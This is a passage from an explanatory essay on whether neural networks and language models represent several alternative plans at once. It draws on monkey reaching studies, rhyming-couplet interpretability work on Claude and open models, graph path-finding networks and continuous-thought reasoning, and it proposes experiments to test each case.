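Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about monkeys. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, Cisek and Kalaska (2005) recorded from a brain area that helps prepare movements while a monkey saw two possible targets for a reach and waited for a cue to learn which was correct. Of the task-related cells tuned to direction, 43 per cent fired when either target was near their preferred direction. Together, the cells produced two simultaneous signals, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the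 correct reach grew stronger and the other was suppressed, as the review *Should I stay or should I go?* describes. This looks a lot like the two routes in the Sokoban network.

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, pointed out that studies of this kind had used single-electrode recordings averaged over many trials. If a monkey plans to reach left on some trials and right on others, the average contains both plans even if no single trial does.

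Cisek and Kalaska used a control to rule out guessing, but Dekleva and colleagues showed that it works only if the monkey guesses evenly. They used recordings from one-target trials to simulate a monkey that makes one plan at a time. The control correctly showed no sign of two plans when the simulated monkey chose between the targets at random, but it wrongly indicated two plans when the monkey nearly always planned to reach for the same target of a pair.

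Dekleva and colleagues recorded from more than 100 neurons at once in each of two monkeys so that they could examine single trials. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* had already used simultaneous recordings to follow decisions as they developed. Dekleva and colleagues first used trials with one target to learn what neural activity looks like for a single plan in each direction. They could identify the reach direction from activity during the delay on 97 per cent of these trials for one monkey and 98 per cent for the other. They also simulated what the activity should look like if the monkey held two plans at once, either side by side or averaged together.

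They then scored the activity from 0 to 1 according to how closely it resembled two plans. The table gives the share of activity that scored above 0.2:

| Activity | Monkey C (%) | Monkey M (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One target | 3 | 1 |
| Two targets, simulated with two plans | 84 | 87 |
| Two targets, actual recordings | 6 | 3 |

The actual recordings look almost the same as those with one target. When the researchers averaged the same recordings over trials, they saw two plans, as earlier studies had. The monkeys favoured one target of each pair by about three to one during planning, which explains why the averages were misleading. The early plan also predicted which target they reached for on trials without a cue, so the decoded plans weren't just noise.

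Dekleva and colleagues' results show that averages of this kind can't establish that an animal holds two plans at once, and the same reasoning applies to the information ratios. The monkeys in the 2005 study may still have held more than one plan at a time. Dekleva and colleagues note that their own task was easier and required no memorising, which may have encouraged a simpler strategy, and that two plans might develop after longer training.

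### A test on a single graph

A network is much easier to study than a monkey. A researcher can record every activation, and the same input gives the same result each time, so they don't need to average over trials to remove noise. Dekleva and colleagues' experimental design could be applied to networks fairly directly.

The researcher would first train decoders to recognise each route from the activations, using graphs that have only one correct route. They would then check that the decoders can detect two routes when both are present, because otherwise a failure to find two would be little evidence that only one is present. For this check, they could make artificial examples by combining the activations from two graphs that have one route each. Some of these examples should add the two routes together in a single vector, because a network might store them that way.

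Researchers could then apply the decoders to a single graph that has two routes. Both routes should be readable at the same layer, because if one is readable in layer 4 and the other only in layer 8, the network may have replaced one plan with another. The codes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used combine activations from many layers, so they can't distinguish this from storing both routes at once.

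Even if the activations contain both routes, the network might represent them as facts about the graph rather than as candidates. One test is to compare activations before and after the network writes its first step. Once it has written "1 a", the route through c and d is no longer available, but it is still true that c and d connect node 1 to node 2. Activations at earlier positions can't change, so the test would compare the last position of the prompt with the new position for a. If the new position contains the chosen route but not the other, the network probably represented the other route as a candidate. This is not conclusive, because a network might also drop a fact it no longer needs.

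A more convincing test would be an intervention that weakens the representation of the chosen route while keeping the graph and prompt the same. If the unused route is a real competitor, the network should switch to it and write "1 c d 2", not the decoy or a path with missing edges. Weakening the unused route's representation instead should leave the answer unchanged and, if anything, make the network more confident in it.

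The result would need to hold on individual graphs, and the researcher would need to report how many show it. Even then, the network might work out the second route only after the intervention has removed the first. To guard against this, the researcher should check that the decoders find the second route before the intervention and that removing both routes prevents the switch. The researcher could also test for selective change by altering only the unused route in the prompt, as in the experiment on Gemma.

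## Rhyming couplets: a planned word and its alternatives

The graph networks receive their options in the prompt, which lists every edge, but a language model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet has to come up with its own. Many words would rhyme and make sense, and the model doesn't need one until the end of the line. Picking the ending early could still help, because the line will read better if the earlier words lead up to it. In one couplet, researchers found two possible endings in the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because both were at the same token position, an experimenter has to tell them apart by their directions within one vector.

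### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model does not plan. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

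To read the activations, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly, then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Features active at the line break made important contributions. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which help to produce "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

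The model computes its activations at the line break before it writes the second line, so they are the same whichever line it then produces. "Rabbit" and "habit" are therefore active together in a single run. Averaging can't have created this pair, although it might have created the pair of chess moves in Leela.

The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself, suppressing a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted "like" through features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led to wording that suited "habit".

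The researchers also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token position in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break, so the injection doesn't simply make "green" more likely wherever it is applied.

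The 70 per cent figure shows that a word placed at the line break can control the ending. It doesn't measure how often the model has alternatives, because the experimenters inserted "green" themselves. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a word the model had planned unaided in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model had no planned word or the transcoder missed it. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they publish the successes. The carrot couplet is good evidence that two possible endings can be active together, but it doesn't show how common this is.

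### In reserve, or produced afresh?

Suppressing "rabbit" makes the model end the line with "habit", but this result alone doesn't show that the model had already planned "habit" as an alternative. Anthropic's summary calls the replacement "a different planned rhyme", which implies that it had. However, the words "grab it" are still in the prompt after the intervention, so the model could have used their sound to find another rhyme once "rabbit" was no longer available.

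A toy model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each word's final logit is the sum of general support, from the rhyme and the topic, and support from the word's own feature at the line break:

| | "Rabbit": general | "Rabbit": own feature | "Habit": general | "Habit": own feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Habit" produced afresh | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| "Habit" in reserve | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In both cases "rabbit" has a total of 6 and "habit" a total of 4, so the probability of "rabbit" is 88 per cent if only these two words are considered. If an experimenter changes the "rabbit" feature from 2 to −2, the word's total falls to 2 and the probability of "habit" rises to 88 per cent. The two cases have the same output before and after the intervention, and differ only in the activation of the "habit" feature at the line break, which is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. An experimenter therefore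 needs to measure that activation before suppressing anything.

For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found "habit" active in the unmodified run, so the model already represented that word when "rabbit" had not been suppressed. This is much better evidence than the replacement alone. But the "habit" written after suppression may not have come from that representation, because a feature can be active without contributing much to the result.

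To test whether the model already represents "habit" as an alternative, an experimenter could set the "habit" feature to zero at the line break before suppressing "rabbit". If the model does represent it, "habit" should replace "rabbit" less often. If the model instead comes up with "habit" from the rhyme sound only after "rabbit" is suppressed, zeroing the feature should make little difference. The experimenter should not set the feature below zero, because a negative value would make "habit" less likely even if the feature normally contributed nothing.

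Another test would use a word that doesn't rhyme. The experimenter could replace the "habit" feature with "green" at the same strength, check that the line still ends in "rabbit", and then suppress "rabbit". If the line then ended in "green", that word would be unlikely to come from the sound of "grab it", and the result would show that the model can fall back on a weaker word at the line break when the strongest one is suppressed. Repeating the original test on many poems would also help show whether the strongest runner-up before the intervention is usually the word that appears afterwards.

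There is less evidence that the two words compete. In Sokoban, removing the connections between two directions left both routes active, which showed that one normally suppresses the other. Lindsey and colleagues describe the candidate words as promoting the features that later produce "rabbit", but they don't describe a connection through which "rabbit" or "habit" suppresses the other. The words may compete only in the final probabilities.

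In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. They trained the two copies together, giving the first a higher reward when the second reconstructed the original activation more accurately. Before any intervention, the description of the activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" repeatedly and "habit" twice.

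This is weaker evidence than the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the two mentions is in the phrase "the habit of a rabbit", where "habit" isn't the ending. The describing network is also a full language model, so it could supply a rhyme for "rabbit" from its own knowledge. The same description includes an invented line about painting in a white jacket, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the network may infer things that the activation doesn't encode. This risk is smaller with a linear probe, because all it has learned about rhymes comes from its training labels.

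The researchers also edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. Steering succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common as endings. The edit changed "rabbit" and "habit" together, so it doesn't show that either can be changed separately. Changing only "habit" to "house" would test this better, because the line should still end in "rabbit".

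### A rhyme sound is a constraint

A feature for "rabbit" picks out one ending, whereas a feature for the sound "-ight" fits "night", "light", "bright" and "might". A model can satisfy this constraint on sound without comparing any words in advance. It could write most of the line, look back at the first line for the sound, and choose a word that rhymes and fits what it has written so far. Claude's activations at the line break contain both kinds of feature, and the sound features activate the word features. The 2026 studies of openly available models mostly concern the sound.

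Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, which are groups of words that rhyme with one another, and steered between pairs of them. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they used

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" − average activation for "-ing")

Each average came from 85 first lines. The lines in a family end in various words, so the average mostly keeps what those words share, which is their sound. The researchers added the vector at one token position and counted how many second lines ended in the new rhyme family. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

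Changing the rhyme also changed earlier words in the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure how earlier words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from each second line and had the model supply it again without the first line. All the models produced a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the wording of the second line had evidently made that rhyme more likely.

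A change in the words before the rhyme doesn't prove that the model had already chosen a particular ending. The rhyme sound could affect the wording at first, and the model could settle on a word partway through the line. "Light" is an obvious choice after "bathed in a golden", but the steering vector at the end of the first line may not have specified it.

Maar and colleagues also found a single feature for the "-ight" family in Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features much as a transcoder does. The feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it is also active at the line break after the first line but not at the one after the second. Both lines end in "-ight", so a feature that recorded only the previous line's ending should be active at both breaks. This one seems to represent a rhyme that the model still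 has to complete, though it doesn't specify a word.

In the steering experiment, the researchers started with a first line ending in "weep", subtracted a feature for "-eep" and added the one for "-ight". The model produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. The published examples end in "night", "bright", "light" and "might", which fits the reading that the feature constrains the ending and something else selects the word.

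In an appendix, Maar and colleagues report the most useful experiment for finding candidates, in which they tried to steer between "light" and "night". Both words fit the same rhyme, so a direction for the sound alone can't favour one over the other. Steering at the line break changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. This suggests that the larger model's activations at the line break carry some information about particular words, although the effect was weaker than for rhyme families. The experiment used one test prompt and a steering vector based on only a handful of couplets, so a poor vector may partly explain the weaker effect. Maar and colleagues also don't report whether both words were represented before they intervened.

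### Finding the rhyme without an early choice of word

Ma and Rui, whose probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break, also measured how this depends on model size. They compared the accuracy of these probes with that of probes at the first word of the second line. If the model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break, the line-break probes should be more accurate. In Gemma 3, their advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest models had a clear advantage.

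Ma and Rui trained these probes to predict the actual rhyming word, but a probe can do well at this using only the rhyme sound. If a model usually follows "fright" with a line ending in "night" or "light", the probe can learn to predict those words whenever it detects "-ight". To show that the activation represents a specific candidate word, the probe would have to distinguish "night" from "light" among lines with the same rhyme, and do so more accurately than a prediction based on the first line.

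Their patching experiment measures the constraint more clearly. They copied the activation at the line break from a prompt whose first line ended in, say, "fear" into one whose first line ended in "fright", and counted any ending that rhymed with "fear" as a success. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best single layer succeeded 63 per cent of the time, averaged over five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word of the first line to the line break accounted for about 90 per cent of this effect. These heads may carry only the sound of that word. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

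Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain how a model can rhyme without a plan at the line break. They traced features in five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, features for "near the end of a line" become active late in the second line. These make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and bring forward the features for its sound, which then help to select a rhyming word. Different features can represent different parts of the sound. The rhyme between "stayed" and "laid", for instance, involves one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d".

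To test these features, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines. At the last word of each, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added those of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40 per cent of second lines used the new rhyme. This is a substantial effect, since the largest model rhymes correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without steering. It meets the paper's definition of forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. The definition deliberately includes concepts, so a model can meet it by representing only a rhyme sound.

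In backward planning, the same representation must make the model write words that prepare for the ending. Hanna and Ameisen found little of this in couplets. They gave the steered models either the original second line or the steered one, with the last word removed, and the models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either. The steered wording didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original.

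This appears to conflict with the result of Maar and colleagues, who found signs of preparation in every model, including several from the Qwen3 series. The results may differ because the tests did. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had to rely on the wording of the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer towards the new rhyme, which strongly pushed the model towards it whatever the wording, so their test could easily miss a small contribution from the wording. Neither test shows which word, if any, the model had selected at the start of the line.

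### Looking for a second word

Hanna and Ameisen did find features for individual words in some of their couplets. In a minority of cases, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in the openings of children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a phrase leading to the word. For example, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". This looks like planning a few words ahead toward a specific word, but it doesn't show that the model also represented an alternative word.

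A probe that predicts a specific future word would not be enough to show that the model represents that word as a candidate either. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four animals would appear. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to the new animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

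The clearest single-word plans in these models come from a task without rhyme. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has an active feature for "accountant" before it writes "an", the article that word needs. Hanna and Ameisen collected many such examples and set the features for the expected noun to zero, which made "an" less likely where the model had correctly preferred it. Where the model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. These changes had almost no effect for nouns that take "a", perhaps because "a" is so common that the model writes it without relying much on a plan.

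This task would be a good place to look for an unchosen alternative, because "bookkeeper" also fits the description but takes "a" instead of "an". Hanna and Ameisen searched only for features of the expected noun, so they would have missed "bookkeeper" even if it was active. A researcher could look for features of both nouns before the model writes the article, and then set the "accountant" features to zero. If "bookkeeper" was a real alternative, "a bookkeeper" should become more likely, and setting the "bookkeeper" features to zero as well should remove much of that increase. As with "habit", the researcher would need to measure "bookkeeper" before intervening, because the description could still produce it as a replacement afterward, even though there is no rhyme sound to do so.

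## Continuous thoughts: several routes summed in one vector

"Rabbit" and "habit" were two directions in one activation vector, and a network could in principle store whole routes the same way. This would be especially useful in a model that passes a full vector from one reasoning step to the next, rather than a single word as an ordinary language model does. The idea works well in theory, but the best evidence for it in trained models comes from small networks trained from scratch on graph puzzles, and even their vectors seem to contain nodes rather than routes.

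### Passing on a vector instead of a word

When a language model reasons in writing, it picks a word at each step and takes that word's embedding, the fixed vector that represents the word, as its next input. If four words had similar probabilities, that input contains no information about the three the model didn't pick.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduce Coconut, a method that uses the last layer's output vector directly as the model's next input instead of choosing a word. They call this vector a continuous thought.

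Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. Each prompt states facts such as "every wug is a blicket", then asks which of two categories Alex belongs to. The facts are the edges of a graph, and the answer is the category that can be reached from Alex. They first trained GPT-2, a small older language model, to write out its reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with a continuous thought, then the first two steps, and so on. They scored the model only on the remaining text during training, so a thought didn't have to encode the sentence it replaced. The finished model solved 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 77.5 per cent for a model that wrote out its reasoning.

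Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one or two thoughts and had it continue in words, to see what the thoughts contained. In one puzzle, Alex belongs directly to four categories. After one thought, the most likely next category was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87. "Rorpus" follows from "grimpus", another of the four. They compare this to breadth-first search, which visits every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on.

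### One step of the sum

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can carry out this search exactly. They set its weights by hand so that every thought has the form

thought = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K) / √K

where u₁ to u_K are the embeddings of the K nodes reached so far. The embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so dividing by √K gives the thought a length of 1 too.

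The small graph from the section on path-finding shows how one thought leads to the next. It needs one extra node, H, which has an edge to F but which no edge leads to:

S → A → B → C → G

S → D → E → F

H → F

Suppose the question is whether G or H can be reached from S. The first thought contains S, A and D, each with a weight of 1/√3, or 0.58. In the prompt, a special token closes each edge, and the first layer has already copied both ends of the edge to that token's position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the edges whose starting node is in the sum, and adds the nodes where those edges end. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, a follow-up, write a simplified version of this step as

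new weight of a node = old weight + μ × (total old weight of the nodes with an edge to it)

where μ measures how strongly attention favours the matching edges. With μ = 1, the step gives:

| Node | Old weight | Added through edges | Total | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.58 | 0.58 (from S) | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.58 (from S) | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0.58 (from A) | 0.58 | 0.45 |
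| E | 0 | 0.58 (from D) | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| C, F, G, H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An MLP produces the last column by removing any node below a threshold and giving the others equal weight. After two more thoughts, the sum contains eight nodes, including G but not H. To answer, the network raises the logits of the two nodes named in the question and adds the weights from the final thought to the logits. G gets both contributions and H gets only the first, so the network answers G.

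The number of thoughts needed depends on the longest distance between two nodes. In the best known result for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in writing, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning could take fewer steps.

They also trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA puzzles. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, the same network solved about 75 per cent and a 12-layer network solved 83 per cent. The trained network behaves much like the hand-built one. As it produces the second thought, edges that leave reachable nodes get an average attention score of 0.71, and other edges get 0.03.

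The two networks may differ in whether their thoughts depend on the goal, which matters for whether the routes count as candidates. In the hand-built network, the sum is the same whichever two nodes the question names, so it describes only the graph, like the pieces of path that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree-solving network. In the trained network, edges on the correct route get a score of 1.72, so its thoughts may depend on the goal as well. But correct routes might also differ from the others in ways the network can detect without knowing the goal. Changing the question while keeping the same edges would help to distinguish these explanations.

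### Reading a crowded vector

A later layer or a probe can check whether a node is in the sum by taking the dot product of the thought with that node's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, each of the k nodes in the sum scores 1/√k and every other node scores zero. A space of d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, with either sign.

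With nearly perpendicular directions, a member still scores about 1/√k. A non-member w scores

(w·u₁ + w·u₂ + … + w·u_k) / √k

The k products have random signs and partly cancel, so their total is typically about √k/√d in size. Dividing by √k leaves 1/√d. For 4 nodes in a vector of 768 numbers, a member scores about 0.5 and a typical non-member about 0.036. As the sum gets longer, the members' scores fall but the noise stays the same:

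| Nodes in the sum | Member | Typical non-member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.036 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 1.7 |

The real margin is smaller when there are many non-members, because some will score well above the typical value by chance. Among 1,000 non-members, the highest score would be about 0.12, almost as high as a typical member of a 64-node sum. A fixed threshold like the one in the hand-built network also works poorly for large sums. A threshold of 0.1 would remove nearly all the noise from a sum of four nodes, but the average member scores below it once the sum has more than 100 nodes.

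Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks can learn to represent features with overlapping directions. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. When five features were usually active, a network with two numbers kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. This works because features that are seldom active together seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. Interference therefore depends more on how many features are active at once than on how many the network can represent.

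The hand-built network's directions don't overlap, so it has superposition only in the looser sense of a sum, without interference. When directions do overlap, they can interfere with each other and make the network's weights harder to interpret. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this difficulty with weights a central issue for understanding a network's circuits in general rather than on one example. It could also mislead a search for competing candidates, because a weight that seems to make one route suppress another might be only a side effect of overlap.

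One experiment suggests that the length of the vector matters in practice. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained Coconut networks of about 15 million parameters from scratch, some shallow with long vectors and others deep with short ones. They measured accuracy with and without continuous thoughts:

| Layers | Numbers per vector | With thoughts (%) | Without thoughts (%) |
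|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

Continuous thoughts hardly help the network with the shortest vectors, which have 320 numbers each. Depth alone doesn't explain this, because a 12-layer network with 768 numbers per vector scored 91.2 per cent with thoughts and 34.1 per cent without. Interference between nodes doesn't fully explain it either, because the puzzles use only 40 different tokens, and 320 numbers are enough to give each token its own perpendicular direction.

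### Which step follows which

The second thought in the example contains A, B, D and E, but doesn't record that B follows A and E follows D. If the graph had edges from A to E and from D to B instead, the vector would be exactly the same. In general, if a network adds up steps separately, "a then x" plus "b then y" gives the same sum as "a then y" plus "b then x":

(a + x) + (b + y) = (a + y) + (b + x)

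This is the binding problem, which also arises in Sokoban when two box routes cross. It does no harm in the hand-built network, because the edges are still in the prompt and the network only has to decide whether a node can be reached. But a thought represents a set of nodes, not a set of routes, so a network that had to choose between two whole routes would need to store which steps belong together.

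One solution is the tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another and arranges the results in a grid. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) be two possible first steps, and let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) be two possible second steps. Then a⊗x + b⊗y is

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 |

The other pairing, a⊗y + b⊗x, has its ones in the other two cells, so the two sums now differ. A later layer can find what follows a by multiplying the grid by a, which picks out the first row. For a⊗x + b⊗y, this gives x.

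The drawback is that pairing two vectors of 768 numbers takes 589,824 numbers, and a route of three steps takes about 453 million. A network could avoid this by giving every possible pair of steps its own direction in the original 768 dimensions. But 40 nodes make 1,560 ordered pairs, so the directions would have to overlap, which would bring back the interference.

Using separate parts of the vector for first and second steps takes up less space, but doesn't preserve which first step goes with which second step when routes are summed. The hand-built network stores the start of each edge in one block of numbers and the end in another, which works because every edge has its own token position. If the edges a→x and b→y shared a position, one block would contain a + b and the other x + y. A later layer could recover which nodes were starts and which were ends, but not which start went with which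 end. The networks that store pieces of path at separate token positions avoid this problem in the same way.

### Are the items in a sum distinct?

Every number in a continuous thought may contribute to several nodes at once, which raises the question of whether the nodes are distinct representations at all. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about beliefs. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from the common-sense idea that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

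Common sense also allows one belief or desire to be active while another is idle. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. We assume there is a fact about which one made her go.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that some neural networks have nothing that fits this description. If a network stores many propositions across the same weights, no part of it is the belief about the keys, and we can't say which stored proposition produced a particular answer. If human memory works like this, beliefs as common sense describes them do not exist, a view known as eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional claim, and only for certain kinds of network.

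*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism, the neural-network approach to the mind, to eliminativism. Corbi, in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, rejects the discrete characterisation it relies on. Other philosophers deny that common sense implies anything about how the brain stores beliefs. Some people have also tried to build a network whose distributed representations act one at a time, but defenders of the argument reply that anything in it that acts separately isn't really distributed.

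The original argument is about beliefs stored in weights, but its two examples give useful tests for a sum of activations. The first test is whether an experimenter can remove one item without changing the others. In the second continuous thought, every node has a weight of 0.45. If the directions are perpendicular, subtracting E leaves the other nodes' scores unchanged. If E and A overlap by 0.036, subtracting E changes A's score by only 0.016.

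The second test is whether one item can be active while another is idle. When the network answers that G can be reached, it relies on C, which leads to G. E is idle, though it would have mattered if the question had been about F. The items in this sum are therefore functionally discrete, even if every number in the vector helps to represent all of them. The argument applies better to a network that has no such directions, or whose later layers respond only to the mixture.

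The nodes are discrete, but that doesn't make them rival candidates. In the hand-built network, no node suppresses another. Rescaling lowers all the weights together as the sum grows, just as probabilities have to share a fixed total. If an experimenter removes E from the second thought, the network adds it back, because D is still in the sum and has an edge to E. The only effect is that F is added one thought late.

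### Several options, or doubt about one

A sum may also express uncertainty about a single outcome, as a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain does, rather than a set of options to choose from. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, similarly says that when a model settles on a word, it may lose a distribution over plausible next steps or an ambiguity about which one is right. The 0.33 for "lempus" fits this reading well because it is the probability of a next word, and every language model computes such probabilities at every step. These probabilities don't meet the working conditions for candidates because they contain nothing about what follows from each option.

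How these networks are trained also favours this reading. Training shows only one correct route for each puzzle, so a network that can identify the nodes one step away, but not which of them leads to the answer, minimises its expected loss by spreading its prediction over all of them. In their follow-up paper, Zhu and colleagues show how this limits μ. A node with two incoming edges from nodes in the sum gains twice as much weight as a node with one. When the sum contains three nodes, this makes the better-connected node 1.8 times as likely as the other if μ is 1, but about 320 times as likely if μ is 10. Such a high ratio increases the loss whenever the demonstrated route goes through the less connected node. Training therefore stops raising μ at some point, unless the demonstrated node is always the best connected.

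In a trained two-layer network, the corresponding quantity rose for about 125 passes through the data and then levelled off, but it kept rising when the researchers rewarded the network for predicting any reachable node. On their account, the network gives several routes similar weight because it is uncertain which is correct.

Knowing how the sum arises doesn't settle what it represents. The two readings are hard to separate because uncertainty also spreads along edges. If the correct route is now at A or D, it will next be at B or E. The hand-built network's thoughts clearly aren't predictions of the next step, since they give S the same weight as the other nodes and S can't come next. But the trained network's thoughts look more like such predictions, because they favour the nodes it has just reached.

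A better test would use puzzles with two correct routes and train the network to follow one of them by a fixed rule, such as taking the route whose first edge appears earlier in the prompt. Once the network had learned the rule, it would have no reason to be uncertain about the next node. If its continuous thoughts still contained the other route, and each new thought extended that route by a step, uncertainty couldn't explain it. The test still wouldn't show whether the network was representing the other route as an alternative or just recording which nodes are reachable.

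### What trained models do with the sum

The evidence is weakest for language models not trained with continuous thoughts. The Soft Thinking method gives such a model a mixture of word embeddings at each step, weighted by the words' probabilities. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models mostly follow the most probable word in the mixture, which suppresses the alternatives.

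Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. When they replaced a mixture with its most probable word, the model's internal vectors barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. This is partly because the average mixture was only about as uncertain as a 96 to 4 split between two words, so replacing it removed little information. Where the split was more even, the words were often prepositions or punctuation marks.

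The researchers therefore also gave another model, Pythia-1B, equal mixtures of random tokens. The token distributions decoded with the logit lens became much less uncertain in the last layers. This didn't happen in a copy with random weights, and the effect grew gradually over training. Learning to predict the next word seems to teach a model to settle on one word. But random tokens aren't sensible alternatives, so the result doesn't show that the model would treat two plausible routes the same way.

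Training designed for mixtures may give a different result. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) introduces Latent-SFT, which trains a model to reason in mixtures of tokens from its vocabulary. This makes reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter, and the paper reports that the chains combine several lines of reasoning instead of compressing one. Because the method builds in mixtures from the start, this finding would be more convincing if weakening one line of reasoning made the model switch to another.

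Most of the evidence suggests that Coconut models adapted from ordinary language models don't sum several routes in one thought. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that disturbing Coconut's thoughts has little effect, and that the models exploit shortcuts in the test data. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from four models trained on ProsQA, and none lost more than 1.0 percentage point of accuracy. When they read the thoughts as words, the final answer was the strongest from the start. The models seem to work out the answer directly from the question and then keep it through the later thoughts.

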